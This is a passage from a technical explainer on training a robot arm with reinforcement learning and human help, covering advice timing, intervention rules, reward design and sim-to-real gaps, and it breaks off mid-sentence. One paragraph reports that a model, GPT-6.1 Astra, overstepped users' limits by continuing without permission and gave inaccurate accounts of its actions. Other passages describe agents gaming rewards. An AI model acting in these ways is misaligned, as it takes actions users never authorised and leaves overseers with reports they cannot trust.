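An agent's poor performance during training is partly due to exploration. Suppose the arm has learned to seat every plug, but it picks a random move 10% of the time, and a wrong choice in any of the last six moves jams the plug. Since 11 of the 12 possible moves are wrong, each step goes wrong about 9% of the time, and the arm seats only 56% of its plugs. The engineer can avoid mistaking these failures for a need for help by testing the arm with exploration switched off.

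Giving an agent a lot of help because of an early low score can make its performance worse. Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, trained agents for 100,000 steps to cross a small grid with pits. The agents could get advice from a competent program, and the researchers regularly tested them without advice or exploration. Agents without a teacher did poorly. Those that took 5,000 pieces of advice at the start did reasonably well, but the performance of those that took 50,000 at the start collapsed. This second group had followed the teacher for half of their training, and the researchers concluded that they hadn't acted on their own policies enough to collect the experience they needed. Agents that were allowed the same 50,000 but asked only in unfamiliar or uncertain states didn't use all of it and did much better.

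The same researchers also tested five simplified Atari games, raising the advice budget from 50,000 to 250,000 in training runs of 1.5 million steps. In Space Invaders, the larger budget reduced the area under the learning curve from 149,000 to 124,000 for agents that took their advice early, about the same as the 125,000 for agents without a teacher. The advised agents' final scores hardly changed, so the extra help slowed learning without doing lasting harm. These teachers were programs, but a technician who takes over at every early mistake could deprive the arm of practice in the same way.

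A weak teacher can also limit how good the agent becomes. In *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation* (2020), a teacher penalised every action it considered worse than its own choice. The student learned much faster at first, but levelled off after a couple of thousand episodes and ended below an agent that used plain Q-learning. When the teacher penalised only the worst possible action, both the benefit and the harm were smaller. However, the result depends on the algorithm. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) presents a method that lets a student reach optimal behaviour even with a poor teacher, though more slowly than with a good one.

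Zhao and colleagues saw both problems on real robots. When they trained a robot to hang a decorative knot on a hook, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as clumsy human corrections accumulated. They also observed that stepping in at every minor mistake made policies rely on help, although they did not test this separately. Their operators therefore gave full demonstrations for the first three to five episodes and then let the robot explore, even after some serious mistakes. If it failed five episodes in a row, they demonstrated the whole task again. This rule mostly picks out weak policies, because a robot that succeeds half the time has only a 3% chance of failing any given five attempts in a row, while one that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance.

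Training also needs a rule for when to stop helping. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program permanently turned off its corrections once the robot completed an episode with fewer than ten corrections. This rule applied only when every episode began from the same position. With varied starting positions, one easy episode could end the help too soon.

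### When a high score hides a problem

The hovering arm never seats a plug, yet it receives about four times the return of an arm that does. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) documents a similar failure in a game with ladders. The researchers wanted the agent to go up whenever it was on a ladder, so they raised the Q-value of that action. The agent began climbing down so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in a loop. The game score could still reveal the problem because the researchers had changed only the agent's value estimates. It couldn't have if the bonus had been part of the reward.

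An engineer can catch this by counting seated plugs, as long as that count is separate from the reward the arm trains on. But a test that counts only completed tasks can favour a model that oversteps its users' limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for carrying out complex tasks with little human help. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing such tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. In some tests, it continued without asking permission or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

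Rare disasters are hard to see in an average. If the arm cracks a socket once in 1,000 insertions and earns 0 on that attempt instead of 0.82, its average return falls by less than 0.001. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had been trained to stand and, after 300,000 training episodes, still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To be 95% confident that the arm failed less often than that, the engineer would need about 330,000 trials without a failure, or 76 days of uninterrupted work.

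Uesato and colleagues used data from earlier versions of an agent, which fell more often, to train a network to predict falls. They then tested the finished agent from the starting positions where the network predicted the highest risk. Finding a fall this way took a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random tests. The method works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. The engineer could do the same for the arm by recording the conditions before each jam in training and testing the finished policy under those conditions.

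### Results recorded while someone helps

Suppose the technician supervises 100 insertions. The arm seats 60 plugs alone and gets into trouble with the other 40, and she rescues 35 of those. The log shows 95 successes. Excluding the 35 attempts in which she helped still gives a success rate of 92% (60 out of 65), because doing so removes many of the hardest cases. Zhao and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the robot finishes it without help, and say that earlier work did not make this distinction. By their rule, the arm's success rate is 60%, which may be slightly too low because the arm might have freed itself in some of the attempts she interrupted.

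The takeover rate is no safer as a measure of progress, because it also depends on the supervisor:

takeover rate = chance of trouble × chance that she steps in when there is trouble

At first, the robot arm gets into trouble in 40% of attempts and its teacher steps in on 90% of those, so she takes over in 36% of all attempts. A month later, she takes over in 12%. The arm may have improved and now get into trouble in only 13% of attempts, with her stepping in as often as before. Or it may still get into trouble in 40%, but she has come to trust it and steps in on only 30% of those. The log would show the same takeover rate in both cases.

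*Q-OIL* (2026) supports the idea that takeovers depend on how the supervisor sees the robot's progress. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs. The robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but before takeovers its progress over the preceding steps had stalled or reversed. The study didn't measure trust, but a more patient supervisor would presumably wait longer before deciding the robot was stuck.

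The engineer therefore needs to test the arm regularly with nobody helping, except to prevent damage. These tests should include the kinds of disturbance that will occur when the arm is in use. When Zhao and colleagues moved the trash bin just as the robot reached for the lid, SiLRI succeeded in 14 of 15 tests, but HG-DAgger succeeded in only one.

### Choosing a remedy

Poor performance is a good reason to investigate, but more teaching may not fix it. The causes below are first guesses, which the engineer should check by watching recordings of the arm.

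| What the numbers show | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Success is low but still rising in unaided tests | The arm is still learning | More training |
| Success is low in practice but high with exploration off | The arm is trying other moves | More training, with less exploration as it improves |
| Return and success both stay near zero | The arm never finds the reward | Feedback, such as demonstrations, advice or subgoals |
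| Success levels off below the target in most training runs | The arm keeps failing in the same situations | Feedback on those situations |
| One training run levels off and the others keep improving | An unlucky run | More training, starting from a better run |
| Return is high but few plugs are seated | The reward pays for the wrong behaviour | A new reward |
| Success is high but the arm causes damage or exceeds its limits | The reward leaves out the harm | A new reward, with blocks on dangerous moves |
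| Success is high with help and low without it | The technician does the hard part | Feedback on the hard part, then more training without help |
| Unaided success is high in simulation and low on the bench | The simulator may leave something out | A better simulator, once the engineer has ruled out faults on the bench |

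## Choosing the moments to step in during training

Once unaided tests show that the arm needs feedback, the technician can give it on only a small share of the arm's steps. She can choose those steps herself, the program can select them and alert her, or she and the program can share the decision.

### What watching and being called cost

In human-gated training, such as HG-DAgger or HIL-SERL, the technician may be at the controls for only ten minutes of a two-hour session, but she has to watch the arm the whole time. In robot-gated training, she can do other work until the program calls her. Each call interrupts that work, and she has to work out how the arm got into trouble before she can help.

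If the program calls her N times, and each call takes her s seconds to switch and h seconds to help, robot-gated training takes

N(s + h)

seconds of her time. Suppose s is 30 and h is 10. Sixty calls in two hours would take 40 minutes, but 180 calls would take the full two hours, and she might as well have watched. If the 180 calls came in groups of three, with one switch per group, they would take an hour. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant requests overwhelm supervisors and that continuous monitoring can't scale to several robots, but they didn't measure either cost.

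Calling her also assumes that the arm can wait. A simulator can pause, and a jammed plug will stay jammed while she crosses the room, but a plug slipping out of the gripper will fall before she arrives.

### When the teacher chooses

In 2013, Torrey and Taylor proposed several rules for a teacher with a fixed advice budget. Their teachers and students were both programs. The simplest rule is *early advising*, in which the teacher advises the student at every step until the budget runs out. It requires no knowledge of the student, and early experience strongly influences what an agent learns later. But it uses advice on easy steps as well as hard ones.

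*Importance advising* saves the budget for states where the choice of action matters. The teacher calculates

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

from its own action values, and gives advice only if I(s) is above a threshold.

Suppose the best move in free space is worth 0.80. A wrong move there adds two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, so with γ at 0.99 it is worth 0.80 × 0.99², or about 0.78, a gap of 0.02. At the socket's rim, the best move is also worth 0.80, but the worst jams the plug and is worth only 0.10, a gap of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.3, the teacher advises only at the rim. If an episode has 190 steps in free space and 10 at the rim, early advising would use up a budget of 1,000 pieces of advice in five episodes, 950 of them in free space. Importance advising would make the same budget last 100 episodes.

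The rule needs a teacher with good estimates of every action's value. A trained program has these, but a technician can only judge roughly where a mistake would be serious. The gap also doesn't measure how likely a mistake is. If eleven of the arm's twelve moves at the rim were worth 0.80 and one was worth 0.10, the gap would still be 0.70, although even a random choice would pick the bad move only one time in twelve.

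*Mistake correction* deals with that problem by adding a condition. The student announces its intended action, and the teacher gives advice only if

I(s) > threshold and the student's action ≠ the teacher's action

If the arm already chooses correctly on six of its ten steps at the rim, each episode uses four pieces of advice, and the budget lasts 250 episodes. However, the teacher has to check every intended move before the arm makes it, so a person could use this rule only in a slowed-down simulator. The rule also assumes that the teacher's move is better than the arm's.

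### When the agent asks

An agent can choose the moments itself if it has some way to estimate where it needs help. One method, which Da Silva and colleagues published in 2020, gives the agent's network several output heads, each of which estimates the action values separately. The agent asks for advice when the heads disagree, which the program measures by averaging the variance of their estimates over all actions:

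U(s) = (1/|A|) Σ Var[Q₁(s, a), Q₂(s, a), …]

Here |A| is the number of actions. Suppose three heads estimate the value of a push at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance is 0.06, which suggests that the agent is very uncertain about the push. If the estimates are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the variance is almost zero. But all three heads learn from the same experience, so they can agree on a wrong value. If every socket in the simulator has a smooth rim, the heads may all estimate the value of pushing against a burr at about 0.80 when it is really 0.10. The arm will then jam the plug without requesting help.

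Another signal is novelty. The program creates two networks with random weights, keeps one of them, G, fixed, and trains the other, Ĝ, to reproduce its outputs for the states that the agent learns from. The remaining error,

n(s) = ‖Ĝ(s) − G(s)‖²

is small for familiar states and large for new ones. This works with any learning algorithm that gives the program access to its training data, but a new state is not always a difficult one. A change in the workshop's lighting could trigger a call even though the arm is doing well, while a jam that it has seen a thousand times would not.

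Both signals usually weaken as the agent learns, whether or not it is learning the right thing. Suppose the technician is away for the first month and the arm learns to push hard at the rim. By the time she returns, those states are familiar and the value estimates agree, so the arm never requests her advice on them. Ilhan and colleagues tested this problem on their small grid by having the teacher join a quarter of the way through training. Their solution, *advice novelty*, trains Ĝ only on states in which the agent has received advice, so a state counts as new until the teacher has given advice on it.

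They also compared different ways of allocating 50,000 pieces of advice in their simplified Atari games. These included Asterix, in which the player collects treasure and avoids enemies, and Breakout, in which the player breaks bricks with a ball.

| When the agent asked | Final score in Asterix | Final score in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11.3 | 54.1 |
| At every step until the budget ran out | 23.7 | 59.8 |
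| At random moments | 16.0 | 86.8 |
| When uncertain | 21.7 | 86.7 |
| In new states | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| In states new to the teacher's advice | 24.3 | 97.2 |

Asking early was almost the best choice in Asterix but hardly helped in Breakout, where even random timing did much better. The two novelty rules did well in both games, with no statistically significant differences between them. However, Ilhan and colleagues had tuned the thresholds of the uncertainty and novelty rules for each game at this budget. An engineer could do that when the teacher is a program, but could hardly ask a technician to repeat the training for every threshold.

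ThriftyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, combines novelty with risk. It trains several copies of the policy and measures novelty by how much their proposed actions vary. A separate network estimates G(s, a), the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task after action a, and the program defines

risk(s, a) = 1 − G(s, a)

The program calls the person if either measure is above its threshold. A familiar jam with a 10% chance of success has a risk of 0.9, so it still triggers a call. The program sets both thresholds from past scores to match the rate of calls the person can accept.

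The risk estimate needs examples of failure as well as success. If the technician has cleared every jam, and the program records those episodes as successes, it will learn that jams are safe. Its risk estimates can then be wrong but high in confidence, just as its estimates of action values can.

### When both decide

Amir and colleagues (2016) divided the decision between the student and the teacher. The student asks for help when it judges that it needs some, and the teacher then looks at the state and decides whether to use part of the advice budget. The teacher doesn't have to watch between requests. In their experiments, which used programs as teachers, this required less of the teacher's attention than teacher-initiated advice and produced similar gains in learning.

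In *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2019) used a rule that depended on both the asking agent and the adviser. Three agents had to cover three landmarks on a grid. An agent asked for advice if its novelty error was above 10. Another agent answered only if its own error for the same state was below 3, so that it didn't advise on states it hardly knew. Under importance advising, the gap in the adviser's action values also had to be above 1. If the asking agent received several answers, it followed the majority.

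In one test, each agent had become moderately skilled by practising on a different layout, and each could ask for and give 5,000 pieces of advice. After 20,000 episodes, the area under the learning curve was 105.5 without advice, 107.3 with importance advising and 112.7 with early advising. Only early advising produced a significant improvement. Importance advising probably failed because the agents' action values were unreliable outside the layouts they knew.

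### When people step in

The rules above are based on one state at a time, but the eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to step in when progress stalled. All eight had controlled robots remotely before. Each supervised a simulated robot arm while HIL-SERL trained it on three tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the robot for about 40,000 of them.

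To measure progress, the researchers trained a separate policy on each task until it performed well, and used its value functions, V\* and Q\*, as a reference. Progress over the last k steps is then

V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

This was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. The study's protocol may have contributed, since participants were supposed to take over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

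Their corrections were often poor. The person's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. During takeovers, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish after a person's action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as many in full demonstrations. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had been at the start. With teachers like these, mistake correction would often replace a reasonable move with a worse one.

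These figures may be somewhat unfair to the participants, because the reference values come from a learned policy and may underrate a good solution that this policy doesn't use. For example, a person might grasp the can from the left, while the reference policy always grasps it from the right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into a rule for simulating a human supervisor:

chance of stepping in = α if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and β otherwise

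Fitting the rule to the human data gave a window of nine steps and a δ of −0.158. The fitted rule therefore responds to a clear loss of progress rather than to a standstill. The simulated supervisor becomes more likely to step in if the value of the arm's state falls from 0.60 to 0.40 in nine steps, but not if it stays at 0.40.

On held-out data, the rule flagged 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the latest action. But people had not intervened at about five in six of the steps it flagged. It worked better as a substitute for people when testing algorithms. Six learning methods ranked in the same order with the rule as they did in training with four real people on two tasks. Neither the action-based rule nor random timing reproduced that order.

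An engineer couldn't use this rule to decide when to call the technician about the plug. The rule requires V\*, which comes from a policy that already performs the task well, and no such policy exists for a new task.

### A bonus for following the teacher

People step in at useful moments but often make mediocre moves. The learning method in the same study, Q-OIL, therefore uses takeovers to suggest where the robot should explore, and gives every step under human control a small bonus. But the robot could learn to get into trouble so that a person takes over and it receives the bonus.

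Suppose the bonus b is 0.025 per step, and the technician takes over for seven steps after the arm pushes the plug against the rim. If a single critic learned from the reward and the bonus together, the seven bonuses would add about 0.17 to the value of the jammed state once the arm had learned to make the technician's moves. The value of the push that caused the jam would rise by nearly as much.

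Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The *task critic* learns only from the task reward, and moves its estimate towards

r + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

r + b + γ Q_task(s′, a′)

Each of the technician's seven moves now receives a bonus of 0.025, and the push before them receives none. The actor learns from the optimistic critic and has a weaker incentive to copy her actions directly. The bonus has less effect as takeovers become a smaller share of the replay buffer. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. Without the separation between the critics, success fell as the bonus grew.

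Four people then tested six methods, including versions of Q-OIL, by supervising 48 runs on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest success rates, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. One person also supervised a real robot arm on three tasks, including inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates there were 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30% less human effort.

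The clearest comparison used a two-armed robot that started from a pretrained policy, because the alternative was the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Success with the bonus | Success without it | Human control with the bonus | Human control without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket (30 trials) | 50% | 0% | 18.1% of steps | 25.2% of steps |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube (10 trials) | 70% | 30% | 10.7% of steps | 23.8% of steps |

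The difference on the backpack task is too large to be luck, but the difference between seven and three successes in ten trials could be. The evidence about how people behave is also limited to eight participants, all used to controlling robots. A novice might wait longer before taking over, or step in at moments unrelated to progress.

### Asking when progress stops

Muraleedharan and J H's method, SPARQ, watches for a lack of progress without needing a reference policy. It measures progress by the agent's average return or by a simple quantity such as the distance to the goal. The agent asks for help if three conditions hold:

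- Progress has worsened by more than a set amount, or has not improved for P steps.
- Some of the advice budget remains.
- At least C steps have passed since the last question.

The suggested value of P is one to two times the length of a typical episode, which would be 200 to 400 steps for the arm. C spaces out the questions to match the budget.

Muraleedharan and J H tested their rule on a simulated arm trained for 50,000 steps to pick up a cube. The arm succeeded 61% of the time without help and 100% of the time with help at every opportunity, which used 26.6% of the budget. The rule also reached 100%, using 13.2% of the budget, but asking for help at random did the same with 12.6%. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the rule picked better moments than random asking.

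The researchers attribute this to the simple task, in which the agent only had to read the cube's position on the table and already received a reward for getting closer. They still prefer their rule because its questions come at a steady rate, without bursts that could tire a person. But if switching takes longer than helping, a burst of related questions may take up less of the technician's time than the same questions spread over an afternoon. An engineer could find out by timing her on both schedules.

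### Handing interventions to a learned model

A program that detects a lack of progress could also try to fix it. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained one to take over most of the human supervisor's interventions. It starts with a value function V that learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. In a successful recording, the target value rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed one it stays at 0. The program then calculates how far recent progress has fallen short:

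R = (1 − Vₜ) Σ 0.9ⁱ [0.005 − (Vₜ₋ᵢ − Vₜ₋ᵢ₋₁)]

The sum covers the last eight changes in value and gives recent changes more weight. The expected gain per step is 0.005. If the arm's value stays at 0.40 for eight steps, R is about +0.017. If it has been rising by 0.01 a step and has now reached 0.40, R is about −0.017. A network learns to predict R, and the program steps in when σ(R) is at least 0.5, meaning R is zero or more. Under this formula, a flat value is enough to trigger an intervention, while the rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues fitted to people required a drop.

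Once the program steps in, it searches a memory of earlier episodes for the most similar situation and finds a high-value state that the robot reached later in that episode. A second network, trained to imitate such recoveries, moves the robot towards that state. If the plug jams, for example, the program might find an earlier jam and aim for the position the arm reached before it seated the plug. A person can still take over at any time.

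On five real tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL cut the share of training steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%, the 57% reduction that Deng and colleagues report. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 test attempts for each method, that difference could be due to chance. On the task most like the plug, inserting a memory module, success rose from 85% to 95% and human control fell from 32.3% to 12.1%.

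Further tests on that task and one other showed that detecting trouble and recovering from it are separate problems. When Deng and colleagues removed the remembered goals, the program identified moments to intervene as accurately as before, but success fell from 95% to 85%. Accuracy was measured against moments that a program had labelled by looking for plateaus and drops in the learned value function, so the score doesn't show that a person would have stepped in at the same moments.

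*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reduced human control much further. Its scheduler chooses among three controllers during training: the robot's own policy, which continues to learn; a controller that steers the robot back to a path from a successful demonstration; and CodePolicy, which carries out a plan made of steps such as moving, gripping and holding. The scheduler uses Q-learning to learn which controller is most valuable in each situation, and receives a small penalty whenever it chooses either of the other two controllers over the robot's own policy.

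| Method | Average success on five tasks | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

In this comparison, UniIntervene saved human effort but did not succeed more often than HIL-SERL. UniIntervene++ did better on both measures, though it still used help from a person or a program on 56.04% of training steps. Most of the work had moved from the person to the helper programs. Without one of these, CodePolicy, the robot's final success rate was 0% on both tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, compared with 88% and 85% for the full system. For the plug, such a helper would be a program that finds the socket, lines up the plug and pushes, which is already a large part of the solution. The 0.77% figure leaves out any time engineers spend preparing that program.

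### What a progress model misses

A model that steps in when progress stalls won't react to harm that occurs while the task is going well. Suppose the arm learns to scrape the plug along the socket's rim until it drops in. The estimated value rises at every step, so R stays below zero and the program doesn't interrupt. A technician would hear the scraping and stop the arm after the second or third attempt.

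The model's estimate of progress also comes from past recordings. If successful attempts always passed close to the socket opening, the model may assign a high value to any position there, including one where the plug is upside down. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate can trigger recovery too early or too late, and that the memory may not help with new kinds of failure. They still expect people to handle rare, unsafe or unfamiliar situations.

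If the program handles all the routine stalls, the technician may have nothing to do for hours and then have to react within a second to something she has never seen. Even if she rarely takes control, she can't necessarily leave the room. If the remaining risks can damage the bench, she needs either to keep watching or to have separate protection, such as a force limit that stops the arm even when it seems to be making good progress.

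Her interventions can also reveal omissions in the reward that automatic ones can't. When she stops the arm for scraping the rim, the engineer learns that the reward leaves out that kind of damage. An automatic recovery can only return the arm to what already counts as progress under the existing value function.

### Withdrawing help

Within an episode, ThriftyDAgger returns control to the robot when the robot's proposed action is close to the technician's and the estimated risk is low. The risk threshold for returning control should be lower than the threshold for calling the technician. If both were 0.5, a risk that wavered between 0.49 and 0.51 would make the program call and release the technician every few steps.

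Over the course of training, the amount of help should depend on what the arm can do alone. A scheduler that sees good results from a helper may keep using it and never find out that the policy has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve short periods in which the robot has to act without automatic help. In each period, the program compares the robot's movement with a successful demonstration, and the robot passes if

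progress along the path ≥ η × progress in the demonstration

and it never strays more than a set distance from the path. Suppose the demonstrated path covers 40 mm in that time, η is 0.8 and the allowed distance is 5 mm. The arm then has to advance at least 32 mm and stay within 5 mm of the path. Moving in circles doesn't count, because the program measures only progress along the path.

The unassisted periods get longer after the robot passes several in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or someone has to stop it for safety. On a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time early in training and 91% at the end, while the policy's success rate rose from zero to 88%. The experiments don't show how much the unassisted periods contributed, because every version with a scheduler used them.

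The test also favours the demonstrated route. If the arm finds a quicker approach to the socket from the other side, it fails the test for leaving the path, and the program gives it more help when it needs less. In Lin and colleagues' system, finishing the task also counts as a pass, but that only helps if the unassisted period is long enough for the arm to finish. For a short task like seating a plug, the engineer could let the arm run whole episodes alone and adjust the length of the help based on how many plugs it seats.

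## Why a policy that succeeds in simulation can fail in the real world

Retzlaff and colleagues also claim that good models can still lead to suboptimal policies in deployment. A "good model" may be an agent that scores well in simulation or, on the stronger reading, a simulator that closely matches the real world.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two kinds of gap. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulator and the real world, for example in how far the same push moves the plug. The *performance gap* is the difference in what one policy achieves in them:

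performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the expected return of policy π. A large reality gap can be harmless if the policy never depends on what the simulator gets wrong. A small performance gap isn't enough for successful transfer, because an arm that fails every time in both simulation and the real world has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues' definition of the aim of sim-to-real transfer, making the performance gap as small as possible, is therefore incomplete.

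### Measured drops

In *CoRMA*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation for three assembly tasks and ran them on a real arm. They compared their method, CoRMA, with an earlier one, FORGE, and shifted the target position on the real arm by about 3 mm to imitate camera error. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The robot's policy learned from simulated demonstrations.

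| Task and method | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, FORGE | 98.75% | 12.5% (3 of 24) |
| Insert a peg, CoRMA | 60% | 50% (11 of 22) |
| Mesh a gear, FORGE | 100% | 25% (5 of 20) |
| Mesh a gear, CoRMA | 92.5% | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Thread a nut, FORGE | 67.5% | 0% (0 of 20) |
| Thread a nut, CoRMA | 91.25% | 59% (16 of 27) |
| Grasp a retractor, full SimRetract system | 94% | 90% |
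| Grasp a retractor, without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% |

In the peg task, FORGE scored far higher than the rival method in simulation but far lower on the real robot, so an engineer choosing by simulated scores would have picked the wrong one. Some of FORGE's drop may have other causes. Its designers built it for a different arm, and Wang and colleagues, who were promoting the rival method, adapted it to theirs. They also counted a real insertion only if a probing check afterwards confirmed it, which may have been a stricter test than the simulator's.

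The retractor results come from a single system, so they avoid that problem. Leaving out the mask, which marks the instrument in the camera image, lowered performance by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 on the real robot. Leaving out the step that smooths the robot's motion lowered it by 8 points in simulation and 36 on the real robot. A designer who tested only in simulation could reasonably have left out both.

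The closest match to the plug is a set of ten plug-and-socket tasks in *SPARR*. Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) chose them because policies already succeeded in more than 99% of simulated attempts. The same policies had only moderate success on a real arm. Guo and colleagues' method succeeded in 95–100% of attempts, a relative improvement of 38.4%, which implies that the unmodified policies averaged about 70%.

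Tight fits seem to make the problem worse. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand trained in simulation succeeded in 10 of 10 real insertions with a clearance of 10 mm, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. Across all the study's tasks, 18 of 60 runs failed. The hand dropped the object in eight of them and ran out of time in six, and the system lost track of the object's position in the other four.

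These results support the claim if the "model" is the agent, but they don't settle the stronger reading.

### What the simulator leaves out

The general causes below come from Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, applied here to the robot arm.

| Source of the gap | In the simulator | On the bench | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction and contact | Rigid parts touch at a few points, with simple friction | Plastic bends, and the plug alternately sticks and slips | The plug jams where the simulated one slid in |
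| Camera images | Even light and an ideal lens | Glare, distortion and blur | The arm aims beside the socket |
| Sensor noise | Random errors of a fixed size | Errors that drift with temperature or depend on the movement | The arm reacts to a force that isn't there |
| Motors and delay | Motors respond at once | Gears have play, and filters and communication add delay | The arm overshoots |
| Wear | Parts stay new | Joints loosen and gripper pads become smooth | Success declines over months |
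| People and objects | An empty bench, or people who follow fixed patterns | A dragging cable, or a hand reaching across | The arm meets situations it never trained on |

Even a short delay matters for a precise task. If the arm moves 1 mm per step and its readings arrive one step late, it is already 1 mm past the position it is reacting to, which may be more than the socket's clearance. The policy then chooses its next move from a position it would not have reached in the simulator, so the error can grow.

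Some differences between simulation and the real world have nothing to do with physics. Real robots often have safety features, such as virtual walls, that their simulators lack. *Physical AI* also describes an *objective gap*, in which the simulator counts an insertion as a success because the part reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. An engineer has to fix this by changing the definition of success, because a more accurate friction model would not help.

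*Physical AI* recommends finding errors in the simulator's physics by sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. For the arm, an engineer could replay 50 recorded pushes in both. This would also provide the independent measure of the simulator needed to test the stronger reading.

### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

A learning agent repeats whatever earns a high return, including moves that earn it only because the simulator is wrong, so it doesn't sample the simulator's errors at random.

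Suppose the simulated plug can pass through the corner of the rim if the arm pushes it at a steep enough angle. An arm that uses this flaw seats the plug in 12 steps, for a return of 0.89, while the proper route takes 20 steps and returns 0.82. Training will therefore favour the steep push, which jams the plug every time on the real bench. If the engineer had checked the simulator against 10,000 recorded pushes, only five of them at that angle, the simulator would have been wrong about those five and still been right 99.95% of the time.

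A policy can fail in the real world even if the simulator has no single large flaw. Suppose twelve moves are all actually worth 0.50, and the simulator's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors average zero, but the agent picks the move with the highest estimate, which averages about 0.66. The more options an agent searches, the larger the overestimate it is likely to find.

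Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that the standard method of training a simulator on recorded data has the wrong objective. It minimises the average prediction error, but the agent's real performance depends on the errors it can exploit. Average accuracy can also be too strict a test. A simulator that leaves out the static on a background television predicts the camera image badly but keeps everything needed to control the robot.

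### How far apart the two worlds can be

The *simulation lemma* limits how much a policy's value can differ between two worlds. Assume that both worlds give the same rewards, between 0 and 1 per step, and that their transition probabilities differ by at most e in *total variation*, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the simulated gripper never drops the plug and the real one drops it 1% of the time, e is 0.01 for that step.

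Let V(s) be the policy's value from state s in the simulator and W(s) its value in the real world. Let P and Q be the probabilities of each next state s′ in the simulator and the real world, respectively, given the action the policy chooses.

1. Each value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

   V(s) = r + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′)

   W(s) = r + γ Σ Q(s′) W(s′)

2. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the reward. The rest splits into two parts:

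   V(s) − W(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − Q(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ Q(s′) [V(s′) − W(s′)]

3. The first part comes from the different odds. No value is below 0 or above 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share e of the probability from the worst state to the best changes the average by at most e/(1 − γ).

4. The second part comes from differences later on. If D is the largest difference between V and W in any state, this part is at most γD.

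5. Together, these give D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

   D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

With γ at 0.99 and e at 0.01, the policy's value could differ by up to 99 out of a possible 100. The robot arm earns its reward of 1 only once, so its values lie between 0 and 1. The same steps then give a maximum difference of γe/(1 − γ), or 0.99 out of a possible 1.

This is a worst case, and in fact no pair of worlds can reach it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation lets a new 1% of the probability go wrong at every step. After 100 steps, all of it would have gone wrong, and after 101 steps more than all of it. They track how much probability is still correct, which gives a limit that real cases can reach:

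D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With the same numbers, this limit is 49.7 out of 100. Lobel and Parr prove that it can't be lower by describing two worlds that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent earns 1 at every step forever. The other is identical, except that at each step the agent has a small chance of entering a state where it never earns anything again.

For the arm, the slip could be the plug falling out of the gripper. Suppose this happens with a probability of 1% per step and the simulator leaves it out. A policy that always succeeds in 100 simulated steps then succeeds in only

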